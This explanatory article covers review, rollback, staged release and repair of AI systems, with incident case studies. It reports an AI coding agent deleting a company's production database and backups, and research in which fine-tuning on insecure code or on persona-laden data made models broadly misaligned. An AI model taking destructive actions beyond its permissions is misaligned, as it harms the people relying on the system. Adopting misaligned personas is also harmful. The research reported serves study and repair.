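# Designing AI Software for Easy Correction, and Independent Code Review as a Safeguard

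## What do correction and independent review mean for an AI system?

An AI system, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or the controller of a driverless train, is software built around a machine-learned model. Developers change these systems often, and some changes are faulty. Independent review and correction limit the damage. In independent review, someone other than the author checks a proposed change and may find the fault before release. When nobody finds a fault in time, correction means returning the system to an earlier version, repairing it, stopping it, or trying to reverse what it did.

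All software needs both safeguards, but machine learning makes mistakes harder to handle. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building products with machine learning, advises designers to treat a model as an unreliable component that will sometimes be wrong for unknown reasons. A model's mistakes also differ from the random failures of steel axles. A train's obstacle detector could be right 99.99% of the time and still consistently miss wheelchair users, and a second copy would miss them too. Designers therefore have to plan for error in the whole system, however good the model becomes.

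### The parts that developers can change

A deployed AI system has at least six parts that developers can change separately.

| Part | What it is | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, learned in training, that determine the model's behaviour | Replacing a chatbot's model with a newer version |
| Training pipeline | The data, reward signals and procedures that produce the weights | Adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal |
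| System prompt | The standing instructions a developer gives the model before any user's message | Setting a word limit for answers |
| Harness | The ordinary software around the model that supplies its context, tools and permissions | Letting a coding assistant run a new kind of command |
| Filters | Separate programs, often AI models themselves, that block or redirect risky requests | Widening the range of biology questions that trigger a block |
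| Configuration | Settings that choose among behaviours the system already has | Lowering the default amount of reasoning before an answer |

A reward signal is a score that training uses to make some responses more likely and others less likely. "Change" here covers an edit to any of the six parts, since each can alter what users get. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the AI company Anthropic traced complaints about its coding assistant in spring 2026 to a configuration default, a bug in the harness and a line in the system prompt. The weights had stayed the same.

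Filters can also be changed without changing the weights. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share one underlying model, and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that let the company offer it to everyone. Anthropic described the earlier Fable 5 as using separate classifiers that looked for risky requests and passed them to a less capable model. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests.

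The harness matters most for agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent always tests the harness and the model together. United Nations University researchers go further and say evaluators should also assess the agent's memory, permissions and recovery procedures. They say a modest model in a well-built harness can be more dependable than a strong model without one. A developer's approval of a model therefore does not cover the rest of the system.

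### The life of a change

Suppose an engineer wants a coding assistant to read large files in pieces so that it answers faster. The engineer edits the harness in a private copy of the code and opens a pull request, a code change submitted for review before it joins the shared code.

In code review, someone or something other than the author examines a change before the team accepts it. Google reviews nearly every code change this way. The author uploads a snapshot that shows how the new code differs from the old, and can run automated checks on it before sending it to one or more reviewers. The reviewers comment and the author revises until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". By default, a change needs at least one such mark. Google's engineers value the process partly because a reviewer can give feedback "unbiased by an author's perspective".

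Independent review is a stricter standard than ordinary code review because it requires that the reviewer's errors and incentives not be tied to the author's. A colleague who misunderstands a file format in the same way as the author can review the code in good faith and still miss the resulting fault.

Tests run before, during and after the review. Some check the code directly, for instance by confirming that the pieces of a file are rejoined in the right order. Others give the whole assistant a task and grade the result. These are harder to interpret because an AI system may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of succeeding on all three of three runs (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Teams therefore run each task several times. They also keep a set of tasks that the system already handles, on which it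 should score close to 100%. A drop in that score suggests a regression, meaning that the change has made the system worse at something it used to do well. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends such tests for reworded prompts, altered tools and new models.

If the change passes, the team may begin with a canary release, which sends a small share of traffic to the update first. Sachto (2022), in *Are your SLOs realistic?*, a Google guide to risk analysis, suggests spreading a release over hours, days or weeks so that engineers can find a problem before it reaches everyone. The team continues to monitor the update through automatic alerts, usage figures and complaints. A fault that passes every check and reaches users is called an escaped fault.

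A change to the weights goes through a longer process. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated the model behind ChatGPT at that time. Staff tested many small adjustments to training separately and then combined them in one candidate model. They trained it on examples of ideal responses, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and reward signals score them. The candidate then went through evaluations on fixed sets of questions, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and safety evaluations that could block the launch. Before the full rollout, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use. Most of these steps check the model's behaviour. Nobody can work out what a change to the weights does by reading it, as a reviewer can with an edited line of code.

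### Four forms of correction

Correction means any action after release that ends or reduces the harm from a fault. It takes four forms, and one incident may need several.

**Rolling back** returns the system to an earlier version. Sachto notes that this usually ends the harm to users much faster than writing and releasing a patch. The cause of the fault remains, but engineers can look for it while the service works normally.

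**Repairing** produces a new version without the fault. This may mean editing a few lines of harness code or giving a model more training. A partial repair can also reduce the problem until a fuller correction is ready. When OpenAI found that a 2025 update had made ChatGPT too eager to please, it first edited the system prompt to reduce the problem, then began rolling back the update the next day.

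**Stopping** takes all or part of the system out of use. In 2026, for example, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and later restored it. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a partial stop, in which a train loses one of its sensors and continues on cameras alone, moving more slowly and keeping farther from obstacles. Stopping an AI agent also involves corrigibility, the system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by those responsible for it.

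**Undoing effects in the world** means reversing what the system has already done. The other three forms act on the software, so they can't recall an email or return a payment. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents, divides an agent's state into two parts. The first is its context and accumulated information, which developers can always roll back by cutting the record off at an earlier point. The second is the changes it has made to its surroundings, and how fully anyone can reverse these depends on the action. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo, resetting a thermostat is easy to undo, and a death in a train collision is impossible to undo.

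Some actions fall between those extremes because people can only compensate for them. For example, a company that ships the wrong clothes can pay for their return. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) presents software that sorts an agent's proposed actions into five classes, from R0 to R4, according to what the person or organisation behind the agent could restore or compensate for afterwards. By default, the software asks for approval before any action in classes R2 to R4. The paper keeps this classification separate from severity and authorisation, which is sensible because a reversible action can still do serious harm while it lasts.

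*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it coded, about 6%, offered any rollback mechanism. It also describes how recovery can cause new harm, as when an agent restarts from a saved state, repeats the steps that followed, and issues the same payment twice. The survey recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it, so that if a record proves wrong, the operator knows which actions to compensate for.

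### How the two safeguards combine

Review reduces the number of faults that reach users, and correction reduces the time each one lasts. A simple formula puts them together:

expected harm = changes × share faulty × share missed by review × harm per hour × (hours to detect + hours to correct)

The formula adapts one that Google engineers use to rank risks to online services. Brown's *Know thy enemy* multiplies the time to detect and repair a failure by the number of such failures a year and by the percentage of users affected. The version here splits the number of failures into three terms to show the effect of review. In "missed by review", "review" means every check before release, including tests.

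In an invented example, a company makes 500 changes a week, and 1% of them, or 5, are faulty. Review misses 40% of the faulty changes, so 2 get through. Each takes 48 hours to detect and another 24 to correct, so the week's changes cause 2 × 72 = 144 hours of exposure. Hours when both faults are live count twice. Multiplying the total by the harm per hour, in money or any other unit, gives the expected harm.

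| Case (invented numbers) | Escaped faults | Hours per fault | Hours of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 72 | 144 |
| Review misses 20% instead of 40% | 1 | 72 | 72 |
| Total delay falls by half | 2 | 36 | 72 |
| Correction is instant, detection still takes 48 hours | 2 | 48 | 96 |
| Review misses 20% and total delay falls by half | 1 | 36 | 36 |

Halving either the miss rate or the total delay halves the company's exposure, and doing both cuts it to a quarter. The total delay includes the time to notice a fault as well as the time to roll it back, so a faster rollback alone has a limited effect. Even an instant rollback would leave 96 hours of exposure, because each fault is live for two days before anyone notices it. Exposure is also proportional to the number of changes, so if the company doubles its output to 1,000 changes a week and nothing else improves, exposure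 doubles to 288 hours.

A canary release reduces the harm a faulty update does per hour. If only 5% of users have the update, it does roughly a twentieth of the hourly harm it would do if everyone had it. Some of that gain may be lost if the fault takes longer to detect with fewer people using the update.

The invented delays are close to those in a real case. OpenAI took about two days to recognise the fault in its 2025 update and about 24 hours to complete the rollback. Other faults last much longer. The harness bug in Claude Code was live for 15 days, or 360 hours, from March 26 to April 10, 2026.

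Companies can measure some of these terms. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, tracks how long teams take to recover from a failed release. In 2023 it narrowed this measure to failures caused by software changes, because the older version also counted events such as data centre outages. DORA also tracks the change failure rate, which roughly corresponds to the share of changes that become escaped faults.

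Davidovič used simulations in *Incident Metrics in SRE* to show that mean recovery times are a poor basis for making decisions or tracking trends. Brown warns that most inputs to the Google formula are estimates from experience, and aims only to get them within a factor of ten. The formula is useful for comparing safeguards but predicts next month's losses poorly.

It also leaves out harm that is instant or irreversible. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single command deleted both, and a 30-hour outage followed. Faster detection could have shortened the outage but not prevented the deletion. The useful safeguards against this kind of harm come before it happens: review of the agent's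 permissions, approval before destructive commands, and backups that the agent cannot reach.

Company records also omit faults that nobody detects. These faults may add the most to the true total, because their hours to detect have no limit. A team with weak monitoring will count few escaped faults and may conclude that its review works well.

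## How is a faulty update rolled back?

Engineers can roll back a faulty update only if, before releasing it, they saved a complete copy of the earlier version and set up a quick way to send users back to it.

### Recording a complete version

Programmers keep code in a version control system, which stores every past state of every file. For an AI system that record is incomplete, because the same code behaves differently with a different system prompt, filter or set of weights. Suppose a team replaces its model and shortens the system prompt to suit the new one. When users complain, an engineer restores the old model but leaves the short prompt in place, so users now have a combination that nobody has tested.

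Teams can give one version number to the whole combination of the model, the prompt, the policy, and the code that connects the model to its tools. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for agents, recommends that an agent's logs record which version of each part was in use. An engineer can then see which combination produced a bad action and restore the one before it.

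Data needs versions too. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which draws on Google's years of maintaining such systems, gives the example of a table that sorts words into topics and that another team updates from time to time. It suggests using a frozen copy until someone has checked the updated table, though the copy may go stale and each extra version costs money to maintain. The paper also describes the notes a team has to keep about its data, for example that the system logged one input incorrectly from September 14 to 17. Without such a note, a team can restore good weights and then spoil them again by training on the same faulty records.

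A stored version is useful for rollback only if nobody alters it later. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes filters that detect attacks on language models. Engineers never edit a released filter. They publish each correction as a new version, run old and new versions side by side, and use a central router to assign each customer a version. They roll back an update by changing the router's setting.

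*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) similarly proposes that when developers continually update a language model, every update should pass predefined checks, leave evidence that others can review, and preserve a workable way to roll it back.

### Switching off one function

Sometimes only one function is faulty, and a full rollback would also remove improvements that work. Engineers can turn off just that function if it has a feature flag, a setting that turns a function on or off while the software runs, without a new release. In the coding assistant that reads large files in pieces, the harness would contain both the old and new methods of reading files, and the flag would set which one it uses. Engineers could turn on the new method for colleagues first, then for a few customers, and turn it off for everyone within minutes if it failed.

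Google lacked such a flag when much of its cloud service failed on June 12, 2025. According to the company's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), Google had added a new check on May 29 to the software that enforces customers' quotas and released it region by region. The faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy data arrived. None arrived during the rollout, so every region appeared healthy. Two weeks later someone inserted that data, and the code failed.

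The new check had an emergency off switch, but Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, criticises the lack of a gradual rollout. An off switch helps after a function has begun to fail. A feature flag would have let Google turn the check on in one region and watch it there before enabling it in others.

A feature flag can itself be set incorrectly. According to Google Cloud (2025), a configuration change on May 19, 2025 turned off a feature flag by mistake. The resulting problems lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes and included slow or failed attempts to create virtual machines in two US regions.

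### Releasing in stages

During a canary release, the traffic that stays on the old version serves as the control. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a handbook chapter for people who run online services, advises comparing the two versions over the same period. If engineers instead replace the old version everywhere and compare figures from before and after, they can't tell whether the update or some other event caused a difference.

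The engineers also have to separate the figures by version. Suppose an update fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic. The error rate for the whole service rises by 1 percentage point (0.20 × 0.05). That rise is easy to miss on a graph of all traffic, but the 20% is obvious on a graph of the new version alone.

How long a canary can run depends on how often the team releases. A team that releases every day can't run each canary for a week without overlap, and Google strongly advises against running two at once because each can distort the other's results. A canary that runs at a quiet hour may also not reveal faults that appear only under heavy load.

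*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb replaced its customer-support assistant with a new language-model product in stages. The new system first worked on copies of real requests while customers saw only the old system's answers. This method, called shadow replay, exposes no customers to faults, but it can't show how they would have reacted to the new answers. Airbnb then gave the new system a small share of live traffic, with an immediate fallback to the old one. At the 5% stage, 1,346 users had the new system and 1,328 formed the control group. Airbnb then expanded the release by region and language, and could still return to the old system during the migration.

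Airbnb also set limits in advance, including at most 1% bad responses and at least 90% correct ones. One development version passed the checks for correctness and supporting evidence but failed an internal risk check, so Airbnb did not release it more widely.

Changes to prompts can be handled the same way. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends testing a new prompt against the previous one, then sending it 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back immediately if results get worse.

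There is little public evidence on how many faults canary releases catch. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* cites an estimate by the navigation company Waze that they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those users notice. The figure comes from an article promoting a canary tool, and it covers ordinary software faults. Those often show up as errors or delays, but a language model can give a harmful answer quickly and without an error message.

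### What a canary can detect

A canary has to receive enough requests to separate a real change from chance. A standard approximation gives the number needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the old and new harm rates, and d is the difference between them. The 16 comes from the error rates the engineers choose. They accept a 5% chance of flagging an update that makes no difference (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as d (80% power). These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 16.

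If an update raises the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 1.2%, then p is 0.011 and d is 0.002. Each group needs 16 × 0.011 × 0.989 / 0.000004, or about 43,500 requests. The table applies the formula to an invented service that handles a million requests a day and sends 5% of them, or 50,000, to the canary, with a control group of the same size.

| Change in harm rate | Requests per group | Expected harms, old and new version | Time needed |
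|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,400 | 24 and 47 | About 1 hour |
| 1% to 1.2% | 43,500 | 435 and 522 | 21 hours |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 24,000 | 24 and 48 | 12 hours |
| 1 to 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 24 and 48 | 48 days |

Detecting a doubling in the rate of a harm takes about 24 occurrences under the old version and 48 under the new one, however rare the harm is, so a rare harm takes much longer to detect. Few companies would hold back an update for 48 days, so a fault of this kind usually reaches everyone. Using all the remaining traffic as the control group would shorten the wait to about 25 days. For a severe harm, even a short wait would be unacceptable, because the method requires the harm to happen dozens of times.

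A canary with no harms is only weak evidence of safety. As a rule of thumb, if no harms occur in n requests, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. The invented canary handles 50,000 requests in a day, so that limit would be 6 in 100,000 after one day. If the update's true rate were 2 in 100,000, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no harms that day.

In practice the numbers are often worse than the formula implies. The formula assumes that requests are independent, but one user may send many similar requests that all fail together. Teams also watch several measures at once, and Google suggests perhaps a dozen at most. With twelve independent measures at 5% significance, a harmless update would have a 46% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95¹²). A stricter threshold makes these false alarms less likely but requires more requests.

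Airbnb's 5% stage was large enough to measure some effects. The share of replies that offered to connect the customer to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, far more than chance would explain. But Zhao and colleagues could not tell whether more customers were solving their own problems, because the 95% confidence interval for the estimated gain of 5.1 percentage points ran from −2 to +12. Most categories of safety-sensitive conversation made up well under 0.1% of turns, too few for precise estimates. Airbnb therefore uses separate detectors that send such conversations to human staff whatever the assistant decides. Such detectors are more useful against rare harms than a longer canary.

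### Triggers, standby versions and rehearsals

An automatic trigger starts a rollback without waiting for a person to notice the fault. The release software compares the canary with the control, and if the gap exceeds a set margin, it pauses the release and sends traffic back to the old version. For agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests triggers such as alerts about leaked data or an abnormal pattern of tool use. Too wide a margin lets faults through, but if the margin is so narrow that it stops many good updates, Google warns that staff may start to ignore the canary or disable it.

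Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback*, tested a more elaborate design on prediction models that retrain as their data change. Every retrained model had to pass a two-stage canary test. The system could roll back if the new model performed worse or the incoming data looked corrupted. After a rollback for corrupted data, it blocked retraining until the data recovered or a time limit expired, because the next model might have been trained on the same bad data.

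The researchers scored each method by its correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When one retraining counted as much against the score as one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the rollback, improved the score on 11 of 13 data streams. A canary delays good updates as well as bad ones, and when the retraining penalty is that low, the delay can lower the score more than the protection raises it. At higher retraining penalties, the full design beat three simpler policies at once on four streams. The score treats all wrong predictions as equally bad, so these results are of little use for judging systems in which a single error can do serious harm.

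A rollback trigger works quickly only if the old version is ready to take the traffic. For a large language model, this can mean keeping the old weights loaded on enough chips to serve all users, which is expensive. To limit the expense, a team can free the chips a set time after the full release.

Rehearsing a rollback shows whether the old version still works after the new one has run. In a thorough rehearsal, engineers install the update on a test copy of the system, let it handle requests and store data, and then restore the old version. They check that the old version can read the stored data and still interprets the flags correctly. They can also time the whole process.

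### Why machine learning makes rollback harder

In ordinary software, engineers can often replace one component and leave the rest alone. Machine learning makes this harder because models adapt to the rest of the system. Sculley and colleagues describe the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one of their examples, a model learns to compensate for an input signal that is consistently wrong. When another team corrects the signal, the model keeps compensating and its predictions can suddenly get worse.

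Rolling back a faulty model can break other models that depend on it. Suppose a company updates a model that scores emails for urgency, then trains a second model on the new scores to decide which emails to answer first. If the urgency model turns out to be faulty and engineers restore the old one, the second model receives scores on a scale it wasn't trained on. The engineers then have to roll back both models or retrain the second. They may not know the second model exists, because other teams can use a model's output without telling its owners. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions so that owners know who uses their model's output.

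Fixed interfaces between components reduce the problem. Airbnb's assistant has one model that chooses what to do and a smaller one that writes the reply. They exchange information in a set format that ordinary software checks, and the system logs each part separately. Zhao and colleagues say this lets engineers find the part at fault and roll back only that part. However, the engineers have to keep the versions of the tools, prompts and checking software compatible.

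A faulty version can also leave bad data behind. If an assistant with long-term memory spends three days saving wrong notes about its users, the restored version will read those notes and may act on them. Restoring the memory from a backup would remove the errors, but also everything true that users told the assistant in those three days. If each note includes the version number of the system that wrote it, engineers can find and check the notes the faulty version wrote.

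Training data can pass a fault on to later models in the same way. Sculley and colleagues describe feedback loops in which a model influences the data that later trains it. For example, if a shopping model wrongly hides a product, nobody buys it, and a later model trained on the sales records may learn to hide it too.

When operators roll back a robot or another system that acts physically, the old version may also face a changed situation. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) says that ordinary online software can send traffic back to the old copy, while a robot's operators must restore the old version and then verify the system's state again before relying on it.

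Many companies build products on a model that another company runs, and may have no old version to restore. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) write in *Test Before You Deploy* that providers can change weights, safety policies or serving software without changing the address that customers' programs use. They cite a measurement in which the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. They also cite three bugs that affected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests. The provider has to fix such a fault, and its rollback can disrupt customers who have already adjusted their prompts to the faulty version.

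Chishti and colleagues propose that customers write down what their product needs from the model, test each need separately, and block any update that fails a test. In a small trial with seven Claude models and 25 prompts, output that required a strict data format varied more between models than database or login code did. One function that passed every test on one day failed a security-related test the next, which the researchers read as a sign of a silent change. They ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary randomness could also explain the failure.

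Blocking an update works only if the customer can choose when to adopt it. If the provider changes the model without notice, the customer can at best use tests to detect a problem, then switch to another model or adjust the prompt. Airbnb avoided depending on a provider in this way by running openly available models on its own servers, where it controls the weights and the serving software.

### Knight Capital: removing the new code spread the fault

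On August 1, 2012, a software fault at the US stockbroker Knight Capital led to losses of more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had written new code for its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The code was for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to begin on August 1, and it reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and had not tested the function again.

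From July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers each day. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work. The staged installation gave little protection because the exchange's programme had not yet begun, so the servers had no orders from it to process.

On August 1 the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and so kept sending orders after it should have stopped. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. The incoming orders still carried the flag, so it activated Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in more than 397 million shares.

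The staff had restored the old code but not the old use of the flag. A safe correction would also have removed the flag from incoming orders, or disconnected the router from the market. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

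### CrowdStrike: the fix could not reach crashed machines

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. On July 19, 2024, one of its updates crashed Windows machines around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike's product includes AI models, but the fault was in ordinary configuration data and the code that read it.

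CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a configuration format that had 21 fields, when the program supplied only 20 values. In the company's tests and in four earlier releases, the 21st field accepted any value, so the program never tried to read the missing one. The July update required a particular value there, so the program tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

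According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new program code in stages, starting with its own computers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Configuration data did not go through those stages. CrowdStrike published the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it 78 minutes later.

The replacement protected machines that had not yet received the faulty file. Many of those that had received it crashed again when they restarted, before they could download the replacement. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart each machine, preferably on a wired connection so that it got online faster. If that failed, someone had to repair the machine by hand, and encrypted machines might also need a recovery key. Many systems were back within hours, and CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs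 on July 22. But the number of machines online did not return to about 99% of its earlier level until July 29, ten days after the 78-minute fix. The hours to correct in the formula for expected harm should therefore be counted until users' machines work again.

CrowdStrike has since added canary tests for configuration updates, which it then releases to successively larger groups of machines, with a waiting period after each step. Customers can now choose when and where to receive these updates. The company also promised to test rollbacks.

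Staged release limits how many machines crash, but it doesn't help those that have already crashed. They need a way to recover without the network, such as software that returns to its last working file after a failed start. A developer that runs a language model on its own servers can switch every user back to the previous version at once. It has less control over models that run on phones, in cars or on customers' servers, and it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded.

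## Can a trained model's behaviour be repaired?

Developers can usually make a trained model stop showing a known fault, but the fault often remains in the weights and can return. If every earlier version has the same fault, rollback can't help and they need to repair the model itself. Suppose a chatbot has recommended an unsafe dose of a medicine since its first release because the error was in its training data. Its developers have six possible repairs. The times below are rough estimates for a large language model and include basic testing.

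| Repair | Typical time | Main cost | Common damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt change | Minutes to hours | Slightly more computing per request | Changes to unrelated answers |
| Output filter | Hours for simple rules, weeks for a new classifier | Delay and computing on every answer | Blocked good answers |
| Fine-tuning on corrected examples | Hours to days | Writing and checking the examples | Lower quality on some tasks |
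| Editing specific weights | Minutes to compute, days to test | Testing for side effects | Errors about similar subjects, and general decline after many edits |
| Unlearning | Days | Testing whether the knowledge is gone | Loss of related knowledge |
| Retraining from an earlier checkpoint | Days to months | Computing power | Loss or alteration of later improvements |

### Prompt patches and output filters

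The fastest way to repair a model that gives a wrong dose is to add a sentence to the system prompt, such as an instruction never to exceed the dose on the label. The instruction takes effect with the next request, but it doesn't change the weights, so the model may still give the wrong dose sometimes. Business customers who write their own system prompts may not receive the new instruction.

An instruction can bring out the behaviour it forbids. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. During training, the system prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. They then asked the resulting models for their names, in the format of the 90 answers. Most of the models almost never claimed to be Hitler when there was no system prompt,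 but some of them often did when given the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The training was artificial, but the result shows why developers should test a prompt patch before relying on it.

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks or replaces the bad ones. When a fault is rare, most of the answers that even an accurate filter blocks are good. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 contains the unsafe dose, and the filter catches 95% of those but also blocks 1% of good answers. In a million answers, it blocks 950 of the 1,000 bad ones and 9,990 good ones.

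### Fine-tuning on corrected examples

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. To repair a chatbot, developers collect questions it answered badly and pair them with correct answers. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps to make the correct answers more likely. To save computing power, developers often train only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter.

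Researchers have tested repair most closely on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples from one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious or unethical answers to questions unrelated to code. Training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had a similar effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains that models learn to act like different "personas" from their training data. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the models trained on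 bad data.

Wang and colleagues then repaired the insecure-code model with 35 training steps of four examples each. Training on secure code cut its rate of misaligned answers from above 10% to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice cut the rate to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. They suggest that training in an unrelated field mainly suppresses the broad misalignment, while training in the original field does more to reverse its cause.

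Later work confirms that many kinds of good data help. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) paired 12 sets of bad data with 12 sets of repair data, and most combinations left little misalignment in three open models. The content of the repair data still matters. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) studied a 14-billion-weight model that had been trained on bad medical advice and gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time. A short round of training on corrected medical answers reduced this to 2.4%, while the same number of ordinary chat examples reduced it only to 14.9%. Correct answers to other medical questions worked as well as corrected answers to the original ones. However, the model's medical answers still scored more than 10 points below the original model's 85.5 out of 100 for quality.

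*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) partly explains when repair works. Training on a particular skill reversed misalignment only where the bad data had damaged that skill.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first realigned a model with only about 40 good financial answers, and further bad training did not misalign it again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and bad training could misalign the repaired model again. Length probably doesn't explain Epifano's result, because the corrected answers in that study had to stay within 25% of the original length.

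The more serious qualification comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless examples. After all 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When the system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code, the rate was ten times higher, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in that format. That rate is low, but a service with a million such requests a day would give about 4,100 misaligned answers.

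### Editing specific weights

Weight editing changes a few chosen weights directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first investigated where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts. The researchers gave the model sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end with "Seattle". Then they scrambled the subject's name inside the model, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Finally, they restored the original internal values at one place at a time. Restoring them in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 of those points.

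ROME treats a matrix W in such a layer as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, represents the subject. Multiplying it by W gives another list, the value v, which represents what the model recalls about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It finds the key k\* by running the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the numbers that reach W.
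2. It searches for a value v\* that makes "Paris" the likely answer, with a penalty for changing the model's general idea of what the Space Needle is.
3. It replaces W with a new matrix Ŵ that turns k\* into v\* and disturbs other entries as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and is estimated from Wikipedia. When Ŵ multiplies k\*, the denominator cancels and the result is exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output shifts by (v\* − Wk\*) times the ratio of (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk to (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*. This ratio measures how much k overlaps with the edited key. The output doesn't change if the ratio is 0, and shifts half as far as the Space Needle's did if it is 0.5. An edit therefore also changes the outputs for similar subjects, and these changes can add up over many edits.

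Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 invented facts. The edited model preferred the new answer essentially every time, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, it preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts reduced that figure to 40.4%. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so a question about Seattle's landmarks needs a separate edit. Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a research tool that changes one fact at a time. It could be used to correct the chatbot's wrong dose, but they did not test it on general habits such as flattery.

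In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) noticed that earlier tests supplied the correct words as the model wrote its answer and cut the answer off at the correct length. When edited models had to answer without this help, six editing methods fixed an average of 38.5% of the questions the models had previously got wrong, compared with about 96% in earlier studies. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate was about 10%.

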